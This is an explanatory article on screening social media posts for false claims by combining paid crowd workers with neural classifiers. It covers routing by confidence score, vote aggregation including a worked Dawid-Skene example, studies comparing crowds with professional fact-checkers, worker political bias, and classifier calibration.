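# Screening social media posts for false claims with crowd workers and neural classifiers

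## What hybrid screening is and what it is made of

Hybrid screening is a method for judging whether social media posts are true. It combines the judgments of crowd workers with the output of a classifier to reach one verdict per post. The crowd workers are non-experts who earn a small sum per task, or an hourly rate, on an online labour platform. The classifier is a model trained to label posts, for example as "true" or "false". Researchers have built such systems since about 2018, mostly as experiments.

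Professional fact-checkers would do the job better, but there are few of them. The Duke Reporters' Lab has tracked fact-checking projects since 2014, and its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a high of 464 in 2024. Of the 141 organisations in 71 countries covered by the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees in 2025, and 38.3% cut staff that year. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) points out that fact-checkers also need a long time for each verdict and tend to check only a small number of viral claims.

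Crowd workers are easier to find, but every answer costs money and takes time. In *Hybrid Human-Machine Information Systems for Data Classification*, Shabani (2023) calculates that getting one answer for each of 800,000 hotel records would cost $40,000 at five cents a task and take days. Posts usually need several answers each because a single worker's answer is not very reliable. Five answers per record would raise the cost to $200,000.

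A trained classifier screens 800,000 items quickly and at low cost, but its weakness is accuracy. He and colleagues note that classifiers adapt slowly when the news changes, that adversaries can manipulate them, and that fact-checkers must first supply the labels they learn from. Their errors are also hard to foresee. A model trained on wording and links cannot directly check whether an event happened, so it can fail on a post that any local resident could check in a minute.

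### One post, start to finish

An invented post reads, "Health department CONFIRMS Millbrook tap water unsafe since Monday. They are hiding it." The classifier labels it "false" with a confidence score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 62% of the labels it gives at that score are right. The system's operators have set a threshold of 0.90. In a step called routing, the system accepts labels with scores above the threshold and sends posts with lower scores, including this one, to crowd workers.

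Five workers now receive the post as a task and are asked to search the web before answering. Four choose "false" and one chooses "true". One of the four has found a health department notice, public since Monday, about a two-day advisory for a single street. Aggregation turns the five answers into one verdict. This example uses a simple majority, so the verdict is "false". The system could stop there or merge the crowd's verdict with the classifier's, which would change nothing here because the two agree.

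Some weeks later, a professional fact-checker reviews the same post and rates it "mostly false", because there was an advisory after all. Researchers score both the crowd and the classifier against this rating, which is called the reference label. The system's answer of "false" counts as correct if the only options are true and false, but not if "false" and "mostly false" are separate options.

### Where reference labels come from

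A veracity label is a verdict on a post's truth, chosen from a fixed set. The smallest set has two labels. *The Future of Misinformation Detection* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2019) defines the task this way, as learning a function that returns 1 if a story is misinformation and 0 otherwise. Fact-checkers rarely use only two. The American site PolitiFact, whose archive supplies the reference labels for many experiments, uses six: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". "Pants on fire" means that a statement is both inaccurate and ridiculous. "Mostly false" means that it contains some truth but leaves out important facts that would give a different impression.

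PolitiFact's Jacobson told the journalism site iMEdD Lab that three editors discuss each finished story and decide its rating, usually by consensus without a vote, while the writer observes. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, the speaker bears the burden of proof, and the editors base the rating on what people knew when the speaker made the statement.

This is careful work, but the resulting ratings are an imperfect standard. The choice between "false" and "pants on fire" is a matter of taste as much as fact. The definitions and labels have also changed. When Bill Adair presented the scale in 2007, "half true" described a statement that was accurate but left out important details; the current wording is "partially accurate". The label "barely true" has since become "mostly false". A classifier trained on the whole archive learns from both versions. The archive also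 consists of claims that fact-checkers found worth checking, many of them by politicians, which is a different mix from ordinary social media posts.

### Scoring a system

One experiment shows how much accuracy depends on the rating scale. In *Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing for Hybrid Human-AI Misinformation Detection*, Zeng, La Barbera and colleagues (2024) took 120 PolitiFact statements from 2022, twenty for each rating, and collected ten judgments on each from American workers on the platform Prolific. They also fine-tuned three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on other PolitiFact statements. (A language model is a large neural network trained on text, and fine-tuning is further training for one task. These three are old and small by the standards of 2026.) They measured accuracy on PolitiFact's six-way scale and on a two-way scale that counted the three lower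 ratings as false and the three upper ones as true. By majority vote, the models were right on 70.0% of statements on the two-way scale and 32.5% on the six-way scale. The crowd scored 81.6% and 42.5%.

The same models can therefore look passable or hopeless on the same statements, depending on the number of rating categories. Part of the gap is due to chance, since random guessing gets half the answers right on a balanced two-way test and a sixth on a six-way one. The rest comes from near misses. Under one of the voting rules that Zeng and colleagues tried, the models matched PolitiFact's exact rating on 38 statements and missed on 82, but 46 of those misses fell on the correct side of the line between "mostly false" and "half true". If those 46 count as correct, the models are back at 70%. With a simple majority vote, the crowd's ratings were an average of 0.98 steps away from PolitiFact's,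 and the models' ratings were 1.09 steps away.

The crowd's six-way verdicts under the same rule, folded into two after the vote, give these counts:

| | PolitiFact: false | PolitiFact: true |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd: false | 30 | 3 |
| Crowd: true | 30 | 57 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right (87 of 120, or 72.5%). Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false (30 of 33, or 91%). Recall is the share of false statements that the crowd flagged (30 of 60, or 50%). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum (0.65), and it stays low if either is low.

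The models' verdicts score 70% on all of these measures when reduced to true or false in the same way. The models caught 42 of the 60 false statements and wrongly flagged 18 true ones. The crowd and the models are nearly equal in accuracy, but a platform that acted on the crowd's flags would rarely accuse an honest poster and would miss half the false statements. The crowd's published true-or-false accuracy is 81.6%, nine points higher than the figure here, most likely because Zeng and colleagues converted each worker's rating to true or false before the vote rather than after it.

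Half of these 120 statements were false by design. The share of false posts in a real stream, the base rate, is probably far lower, and a lower base rate reduces precision. Suppose one post in twenty is false, and the crowd still catches half of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. Of 1,000 posts, it would flag about 72, and only 25 of those would be false, a precision of roughly 34%. A system that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 95%.

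### Four ways to join the two

Routing, as in the Millbrook example, is the cheap option. Shabani calls this design high-confidence switching. If the classifier settles four posts in five, the $200,000 bill falls to $40,000. The results then depend on how reliable the confidence score is, because workers never see a post that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

In merging, the crowd and the classifier both judge the same post, and a rule combines their verdicts. Merging on every post saves no money on workers, so the gain has to come from accuracy, which improves only if the two sources make different mistakes. They did in the experiment with 120 statements, where the models never used the "pants on fire" rating, while the crowd identified nine of the twenty statements that deserved it.

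Crowd answers can also go into the model. Workers may label a batch of posts to train the classifier, so that the operators pay once and the classifier runs alone afterward. Or the workers' answers may serve as inputs each time the model assesses a post. The thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes models trained to predict the exact verdicts of PolitiFact and the Australian service RMIT ABC Fact Check from workers' ratings on several dimensions of truthfulness and records of how the workers behaved. Combining several kinds of information, including web searches, proved useful. Because such a model uses the workers' answers as evidence, a worker who is reliably wrong can be as informative as one who is right.

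In the remaining arrangement, workers see the model's answer while they judge a post. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared workers who judged statements with and without a language model's label and explanation. Seeing the model's answer may save workers time and help them catch something they would have missed, but it makes their judgments less independent. If five workers all defer to one model, they supply only one opinion, and majority voting will make it look like agreement.

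A system can use both classifiers and crowd workers, and keep professional fact-checkers in reserve. *Combining human intelligence and machine learning for fact-checking* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) proposed a framework that interleaves automatic methods, crowd workers and experts.

### From trending topics to language models

The early work used crowds to train classifiers. For *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) collected more than 2,500 topics that had produced bursts of tweets in 2010. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, sorted a sample of them into news and chat, and a classifier trained on those answers picked out 747 news topics from the full collection. Seven workers then read ten tweets on each news topic and rated it almost certainly true, likely to be false or almost certainly false, or said they could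 not decide. The researchers had dropped another option, "likely to be true", because workers in a trial round chose it for nearly everything. A label needed five of the seven votes, which left 306 topics as true, 302 as likely or almost certainly false, and 139 as ambiguous.

A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, then reproduced the crowd's labels with 86% accuracy on the 608 clear topics, with an F1 of 0.87 for the false ones. The tree split first on the share of tweets that contained a link. The result is narrower than it sounds because Castillo and colleagues wanted to model believability, and the workers judged from the tweets in front of them, so a false story that sounded right went into the data as true. Leaving out the 139 topics on which the workers disagreed also made the test easier.

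Crowd workers had been labeling training data, but around 2018 they began to take part in the running system. Shaban Shabani and Maria Sokhn built a system that sent news articles to paid workers when its classifier was uncertain, and Guo and colleagues soon listed hybrid human-machine systems among the field's promising directions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built systems that fed workers' answers about pandemic posts into neural classifiers.

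Language models changed the machine half of hybrid screening, since an operator can now ask one for a verdict without training a classifier. The quality of that verdict depends heavily on what the model has to read. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a test on PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024, a crawl of 25,224 claims before cleaning. It urges caution about using chatbots as political fact-checkers, even with reasoning and web search switched on. The same models did well when given a curated database of existing fact-checks. Stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap is probably out of date, but the dependence on evidence that somebody has to gather may last longer. Fact-checkers seem to expect that people will still be needed. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations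 had built AI tools into their work by 2025, but only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead within three years.

The crowd half has also changed, and more abruptly. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Its workers also became unavailable through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, where customers had used them to label data and review work by hand. Surviving alternatives include CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) and Prolific, though CloudResearch's toolkit for running studies on Mechanical Turk stopped the day the platform closed. Gordon's *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era* (2026), written for Prolific, describes a steep fall in the quality of Mechanical Turk's samples in recent years. Prolific was a competitor and had an interest in making this criticism, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing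 Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) gives it some outside support, citing a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI to complete their tasks.

Nobody can now repeat the Mechanical Turk experiments on the original platform, and a new run elsewhere will use different workers at different prices. If workers on any platform secretly consult a language model, a system built to combine independent human and machine judgments may be combining two models' answers while paying for human judgment.

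## How crowd workers judge posts and how their answers are merged

Mechanical Turk is no longer available, but researchers had already begun moving the tasks they developed there to Prolific. The old experiments still show how these tasks work and what can go wrong.

### Inside a task

Early in the pandemic, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues asked American workers on Mechanical Turk to rate 60 statements about COVID-19, ten from each of PolitiFact's six categories (*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, 2021). Each worker first filled in a questionnaire on age, education and political views, then answered three short puzzles that test whether people think past the obvious wrong answer. The worker then saw eight statements, each with its speaker and year. For each one, the worker searched the web, chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, pasted in the URL of the page that supported it and wrote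 at least 15 words of explanation.

Six of the eight statements counted. The other two were test questions written by the researchers, one plainly true and one plainly false. Workers failed if they did not rate the false one lower than the true one, or if they spent less than ten seconds on a judgment. Ten workers judged each statement.

The pay was $1.50 for a set of eight statements, or about 19 cents each. The researchers had tried to match the American minimum wage, but the average times they report add up to about 30 minutes per set, or roughly $3 an hour. Of the 334 workers who took part, 188 quit, 46 failed the checks and 100 finished. The crowd's verdict therefore comes from the people who finished, who may differ from those who left.

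The workers had to use a search engine that removed PolitiFact from its results. Roitero and colleagues explain that about 73% of workers in an earlier experiment by the same research group had used PolitiFact's own site to answer. Even with PolitiFact blocked, workers could still use other fact-checks. The COVID-19 workers cited Snopes, another fact-checking site, most often, with 11.8% of the links. FactCheck.org and WRAL, a broadcaster that uses PolitiFact's rating scale, had 6.8% each. These experiments thus partly measure whether workers can find an existing fact-check, which is a useful skill but does not help with a post that no fact-checker has looked at yet.

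The choice of rating scale seems to matter less. The same group had compared scales with three, six and a hundred levels, and agreement with fact-checkers was similar on all of them, according to Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*.

### One verdict from many answers

Suppose five workers rate a post on PolitiFact's six-point scale, with 0 for "pants on fire" and 5 for "true", and their answers are 0, 0, 3, 4 and 5. The most common answer is 0, so a vote among the six ratings labels the post false. The median, or middle answer, is 3, "half true", which counts as true on a two-way scale. The mean is 2.4, just below the midpoint of 2.5, so averaging also labels the post false. If the operators convert each answer to true or false before counting, "true" wins by three votes to two.

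The choice of merging rule matters less with ten reasonably good workers. In the COVID-19 experiment, the mean came closest to PolitiFact's ratings, followed by the median and then the majority vote. *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024) compared the same three rules on newer political statements and found no significant difference in the size of their errors.

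All three rules treat careful and careless workers alike. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which dates from 1979, gives workers different weights without needing any reference labels. *Unsupervised Crowdsourcing with Accuracy and Cost Guarantees* (Didwania, Nair and Hemachandra, 2022) describes the model behind it, in which each worker has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. Because neither the true labels nor the workers' error rates are known, the algorithm starts with a guess about the labels. It uses those labels to estimate each worker's error rates, then uses the error rates to calculate the most probable labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

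Here are three invented workers and seven posts:

| Post | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | false | false |
| 5 | true | true | true | true |
| 6 | true | true | true | true |
| 7 | false | true | true | true |

The first step takes the majority labels as correct, which gives four false posts and three true ones. Ana labeled all four false posts correctly but called one true post false. Ben and Cleo each called two false posts true and made no mistakes on the true ones.

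The next step uses these rates to recalculate the labels. Take post 7, where Ana said "false" and the others said "true". The calculation multiplies the share of posts with a given label by the chance of getting these three answers to such a post:

- If post 7 is false: 4/7 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/7
- If post 7 is true: 3/7 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/7

The two results are equal, so post 7 goes from a two-to-one majority to a 50% probability of being false. The other six posts keep their labels.

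In the second round, post 7 counts as half a false post and half a true one. Ana's error rate on true posts drops from 1/3 to 1/5, and Ben's and Cleo's error rates on false posts rise from 1/2 to 5/9. Ben and Cleo say "true" so often that their two votes together count for less than Ana's one, so the probability that post 7 is false rises to 74%. More rounds bring it close to 100%.

This answer may be wrong. Perhaps post 7 is true and Ana is a little harsh, but seven posts are far too few to tell. The algorithm also assumes that workers make mistakes independently and, as Didwania and colleagues note, that all items are equally hard. Social media posts probably violate both assumptions. If most of the workers believe the same rumour, the algorithm treats their agreement as a sign of skill and gives them more weight.

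Estimating a worker's error rates also takes many answers, more than a worker who leaves after judging eight posts provides. Didwania and colleagues instead estimate a single confusion matrix for a whole class of workers, such as those with high approval ratings. In their analysis, if workers are right with probability c on true and false posts alike, the minimum number of answers needed for a given reliability is inversely proportional to c log(2c) + (1 − c) log(2(1 − c)). By that formula, one answer from a worker who is right 75% of the time is worth about 6.5 answers from workers who are right 60% of the time, so the less accurate workers would be worse value even at a fifth of the price per answer.

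### Why numbers help, and when they stop

Suppose five workers are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are right, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90.

Seven workers raise the majority vote's accuracy to 93% and nine raise it to 95%, so each extra pair adds less than the pair before. On posts that fool most people, majority voting lowers accuracy. If each worker has a 40% chance of being right, the majority vote of five workers is right 32% of the time, and a bigger crowd does worse.

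Most of the gain from majority voting depends on workers making independent errors. Suppose the top search result is misleading for one post in five, and every worker falls for it. If each worker is right on 93.75% of the other posts, the average worker is still right on 75% of all posts. A majority of five is right on almost all of the other posts but on none of those with misleading results, for a total of about 80%. The gain over a single worker shrinks from fifteen points to five, and even a thousand workers could not raise the total above 80%.

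La Barbera and colleagues drew random groups of one to ten workers from three experiments and measured how well each group's average agreed with the fact-checkers. Agreement rose at first and levelled off at eight to ten workers.

### How close crowds come to fact-checkers

Fact-checkers often disagree with each other, which limits how well any crowd can match them. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three professional fact-checkers to research 207 news articles from a larger set that Facebook's systems had flagged as possibly false, widely shared, or about civic or health topics. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different category for 8.7%. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 across all articles and 0.56 on political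 ones.

The crowd was 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk, who read only the headline and opening of each article. Half of them also saw who had published it. For the workers who saw the publisher, the average rating of eight workers, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly below 0.62. With 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings of an article cost roughly 90 cents.

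The crowd matched the fact-checkers more often when the fact-checkers agreed with each other. When most of the fact-checkers had rated one article true but not the other, 26 workers who knew the publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and below 80% for the rest.

However, Allen and colleagues' main comparison was biased in the crowd's favor. They scored the workers against the average of three fact-checkers, but scored each fact-checker against one colleague at a time. An average is easier to match because it contains less random error than one person's rating. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) noticed this in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* and used the appendix's comparison with single fact-checkers instead. On that basis, about fifty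 workers did slightly worse than one professional, which is still a good result given that they had read only a headline and a sentence or so.

In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report a more discouraging result from their team at New York University. On each of 39 days, the team took the most popular article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites. They sent each article to professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans, who had to judge it within 72 hours of publication. Crowds that followed simple voting rules matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, or 64% if they included only people with high political knowledge. A single fact-checker matched the verdict of the others 72.8% of the time.

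Some of this gap could be chance. Resnick and colleagues point out that with 135 articles, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. They also had their own workers judge 98 of the articles from low-quality sites, weeks or months after publication, and nineteen of those workers were enough to beat a panel of three journalists. Ordinary people were evidently able to judge the articles. A likelier problem is that there was little information for anyone to find in the first three days, although the two teams also recruited and screened their workers differently.

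### Making workers look for evidence

Resnick and colleagues tested whether workers judge better if they have to do some research. They took 368 articles, including those from both earlier experiments, and had workers score how misleading each one was from 1 to 7. They randomly assigned workers to one of three versions of the task. Some workers just opened the article and rated it. Some also had to search for evidence and paste in the best link they found. The rest instead reviewed up to four links the searchers had found, including the most popular choices among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

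Each version collected 54 ratings per article, 18 from each political group. Four journalists rated the same articles. To make the comparison fair, the researchers scored both workers and journalists on how well their average rating predicted the rating of one journalist outside the panel.

| | Article only | Own search | Other workers' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
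| Workers needed to match two journalists | over 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | over 54 | 15.2 | over 54 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A single worker did about equally well searching independently or using links other people had found. In groups of five or more, workers who had searched for themselves did better. Resnick and colleagues suspect that workers who read the same links made the same mistakes, as in the misleading-search example above. Shared links brought liberals' and conservatives' judgments closer together, so an operator who cares most about partisan agreement might still prefer them.

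The experiment also shows that averaging ratings from more workers makes the result more consistent but does not remove all disagreement with journalists. In the version with independent searches, the correlation between any two workers' ratings was 0.47. Between the averages of two groups of eighteen, it was 0.94, so replacing the whole crowd at that size would hardly change the verdicts. The correlation between such a group and a journalist was only 0.74, partly because journalists also differ from each other (the correlation between their ratings was 0.65) and partly because workers as a group judge some articles differently from journalists.

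The benefit of searching may be smaller than it looks. Workers had to pass a quiz on the instructions and get at least two of four political knowledge questions right. Only 28% of those assigned to do their own search qualified, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read the article, so the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with. Facebook funded the study, and Resnick had been a paid consultant to the company.

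Workers also earned more for doing research, at $1 an article instead of 50 cents. Resnick and colleagues estimate that matching one journalist takes four workers with research, at a cost of $4, or eleven without, at $5.50. By the figures in the table, however, eight workers without research would be enough, and they would also cost $4. Research is therefore worth paying for only if an operator wants to do better than one journalist. Both versions were slow, with the last rating of an article typically arriving 17 to 19 hours after the researchers posted it.

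### Why some crowds did so badly

Workers who search for evidence can still judge statements poorly. Soprano and colleagues also required workers to find a web page to support each rating, and collected ten judgments on each of 180 statements, 120 from PolitiFact and 60 from Australia's RMIT ABC Fact Check. La Barbera and colleagues calculated that this crowd was right on 57.1% of the statements on a true-or-false scale, which is close to guessing. A later crowd with a very similar task scored 58.0%.

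Soprano and colleagues wanted to know why a statement was misleading as well as whether it was, so they asked workers about seven separate qualities, such as precision, neutrality and the speaker's trustworthiness. Workers also gave an overall rating and answered a question about confidence, which made nine answers per statement. The task paid $2 for judging eleven statements, or 99 answers in all. Of the 681 people who started, 200 finished.

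La Barbera and colleagues set out to improve on this. They moved the task to Prolific, raised the pay from about $7.25 to $10.80 an hour, cut the eleven statements to eight and dropped the reasoning puzzles. They kept the seven qualities but led workers through each statement in steps, where the old version had put everything on one screen. They also replaced statements from 2007 to 2015 with 120 from 2022, for which the evidence was easier to find online. This time 200 of 273 workers finished, and accuracy was 81.7%. (This appears to be the crowd that Zeng and colleagues compared with language models.)

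Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell which change helped most. La Barbera and colleagues suspect that the quality of the workers mattered most, but they call this speculation. An earlier Mechanical Turk crowd reached 84.1% on PolitiFact statements, but about 73% of those workers had consulted PolitiFact itself, so the score is only weak evidence against their view.

An operator with no reference labels can still get some warning of a bad crowd from how much the workers agree with one another, though this check fails when workers share a mistake. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.09 for Soprano and colleagues' crowd and 0.22 for the Prolific crowd. In the Prolific crowd, the workers who agreed most with other workers also tended to agree most with PolitiFact (a correlation of 0.79).

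Timing and practice also affect workers' judgments. Roitero and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 task over four months with new and returning workers, and *In Crowd Veritas* reports that the judgments improved over time.

These crowds worked between 2020 and about 2023, mostly before workers could easily have a chatbot do the job. Other research now builds on the favourable results. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025), for instance, cites earlier experiments for the claim that fairly small groups of non-experts can be about as accurate as experts. A new test on today's platforms would be more useful than citing the earlier results again.

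### Biased workers and balanced panels

Crowd workers tend to rate statements as truer than they are. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the judgments of Soprano and colleagues' 200 workers after converting all ratings to a scale of −1 (false), 0 (in between) and 1 (true). On average, the workers rated statements 0.32 too high. A second experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance, found the same tendency.

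The wording of the task may have contributed, because Soprano and colleagues asked workers how far they agreed that a statement was truthful, and people often find it easier to agree than to disagree. But the Prolific crowd, which used PolitiFact's own scale, also missed half of the false statements when its six-way majority verdicts were reduced to true or false. A simple remedy is to raise the average rating required to call an article true. Allen and colleagues got the best results with a cutoff slightly above the midpoint.

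Draws and colleagues link the errors to overconfidence and the affect heuristic, which here means rating a statement as more truthful because one likes the speaker. In the reanalysed data, workers who felt surer of their judgments made larger errors, so giving them extra weight would have made the verdicts worse. In the Prolific crowd, higher confidence was weakly associated with higher accuracy. An operator would therefore need to check how confidence relates to accuracy in a particular crowd before using it.

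Workers' politics also affected their judgments, though how much varied by experiment. In the reanalysis, Republicans and very conservative workers overrated statements more than others did, and there were signs that workers overrated their own side's statements most. The average worker was more accurate about political opponents, because slight hostility offset the general tendency to believe statements. In the COVID-19 experiment, only the very conservative workers stood out, choosing PolitiFact's exact rating 13% of the time, compared with 21% for both conservative and very liberal workers.

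The gap was wider in Resnick and colleagues' experiment. Among workers who did their own search, it took about two liberals to match one journalist, but between five and six conservatives. The researchers had no independent way to check whether the liberals were closer to the truth. If journalists lean liberal, liberal workers will agree with them more often even when both are wrong.

A politically balanced panel deals with part of this problem. If liberals rate a claim one step too high and conservatives one step too low, the average is right. Balance also seems to reduce accuracy only a little. In Allen and colleagues' data, 26 Democrats did not agree with the fact-checkers significantly better than a balanced group of 26 did. However, an all-Democrat crowd needed only about half as many people to match the level of agreement among the fact-checkers. For a platform facing accusations of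 bias, a few extra workers may be worthwhile.

La Barbera and colleagues think their results further support mixed crowds. Democrats were right 75.8% of the time, independents 76.1% and Republicans 65.4%, all below the 81.7% of the whole crowd. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 22% of the workers were Republicans. With ten workers per statement, a Republican verdict would be based on about two answers, and such a small group would probably be less accurate than a larger one whatever its politics.

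Balanced panels are also harder to fill. In the version of Resnick and colleagues' task with independent searches, 247 liberals took part but only 146 conservatives, so the typical conservative had to rate 17 articles and the typical liberal 11. The conservative ratings came from a smaller pool of people, so each person's quirks had more influence on the verdicts.

Balancing cannot remove a mistake that both sides make, such as overrating truthfulness. It also suits the United States better than many other places, because its two main parties are about the same size. Allen and colleagues warn that where one group is much larger than another, averaging could let the majority certify falsehoods about a minority.

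## What a classifier's score says about a post

The Millbrook post went to five workers because the classifier's confidence score was only 0.62. Whether that was a good reason depends on how the classifier computed the score and what information it used.

### From words to a score

A neural network works with numbers, so the classifier first cuts the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of several hundred numbers. BERT passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's numbers based on the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers in a post about rivers than in a post about loans. A final layer reduces the numbers to one raw output per label. RoBERTa has nearly the same design but had more training.

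BERT's original training consists mostly of guessing missing words, which does little to help it sort true posts from false ones. Fine-tuning runs labeled posts through the network and adjusts its weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. On *BharatGather* (2026), a dataset about public events in India, BERT with its original weights frozen got 58.6% of the items right and put nearly every item in the more common class. After full fine-tuning, the average of its F1 scores for the two classes was 0.96. The dataset relies on synthetic text, though, and real posts may be harder.

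Suppose the raw outputs for the Millbrook post are 1.2 for "false" and 0.7 for "true". The softmax step turns them into positive values that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each output, then divides each result by the total:

- "false": e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.7) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 2.01) = 0.62
- "true": e^0.7 / (e^1.2 + e^0.7) = 2.01 / (3.32 + 2.01) = 0.38

The confidence score is the larger of the classifier's two values, and it depends only on the gap between the raw outputs. A gap of 0.5 gives a score of 0.62, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. The two values sum to one whatever the text is about, so a cake recipe would also get a label and a score, possibly a high one.

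### What the model has to go on

The raw outputs may reflect the wording of the post, facts the model stored during training, or evidence it retrieved for this post. The softmax formula is the same in every case, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which of these it reflects.

A classifier can get excellent test results from wording alone. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular dataset of 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. But a classifier given only each article's subject category got every label right, because the real and fake articles had no categories in common.

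Verma then removed obvious clues, the agency's name and duplicate articles, but a simple word-counting classifier's F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the thousand most predictive words still left it at 0.926. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real articles, while "video" and "getty", from photo credits, pointed to fake ones. The classifier had learned to recognise a news agency's house style. Since the dataset contains no false stories from Reuters and no true ones from the flagged sites, distinguishing truth from style does not improve a model's score.

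A classifier like this would count the capital letters and "They are hiding it" against the Millbrook post even if every word were true. It would probably miss a false claim written in the flat tone of a news agency.

Stored knowledge can help a model recognize familiar falsehoods, but it is a weak basis for political fact-checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* covers 15 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. On more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, the standard models without search had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged across the six ratings. Random guessing would score about 0.16. Reasoning models did little better. Models also have no stored facts about events that happened after their training data ended.

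Retrieved evidence gives the model something to check the claim against. In the same test, web search brought moderate gains, while the curated database of fact-checks raised GPT-4o's score to 0.90. However, each database entry summarized a PolitiFact article and ended with the verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. Like the crowd workers' use of existing fact-checks, this does not help with a new claim, for which the model must evaluate whatever sources a search turns up.

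### When 80% should mean 80%

In a well-calibrated classifier, 80 out of 100 labels with a score of 0.80 are right. The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short of this is the expected calibration error, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, calculate by sorting the labels into bins by confidence:

expected calibration error = Σ (posts in bin / all posts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

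Here is an invented classifier with 100 posts in three bins:

| Confidence | Posts | Average confidence | Labels right | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 (84%) | 0.50 × 0.11 = 0.055 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 (70%) | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| Below 0.70 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 (60%) | 0.20 × 0 = 0 |

The calibration error is 0.085. If the system accepts every label with a score above 0.90 and sends the other posts to workers, the workers can correct 17 of the classifier's 25 mistakes, though their reviews cost money. The other eight mistakes are in the top bin, which the workers don't review. Even if the workers never made a mistake, the system could label at most 92 of the 100 posts correctly.

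Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Guo and colleagues offer a likely reason. Once a network labels nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by pushing its confidence closer to 100%. During this phase, the error rate of one of their image classifiers on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse. Larger networks were more prone to the problem.

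Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence by dividing its raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax step. The operator picks the T that makes the probabilities best fit the labels on a set of posts not used to train the network. A T above 1 lowers confidence. For example, if the two raw outputs for a post are 4 apart, the score is 0.98. Setting T to 2 halves the gap and lowers the score to 0.88. If posts scoring below 0.90 go to the crowd, this post is now one of them.

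Temperature scaling doesn't change the label, because the larger output stays larger. With two labels, it also doesn't change the ranking of posts by confidence. The operator in this example could have sent the same posts to the crowd by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.988. Temperature scaling makes it easier to choose a sensible threshold, but it doesn't make the classifier better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

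Routing depends on that separation, which good calibration does not guarantee. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can have zero calibration error if it gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. If the invented classifier above gave all 100 labels a score of 0.75, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which posts need a worker.

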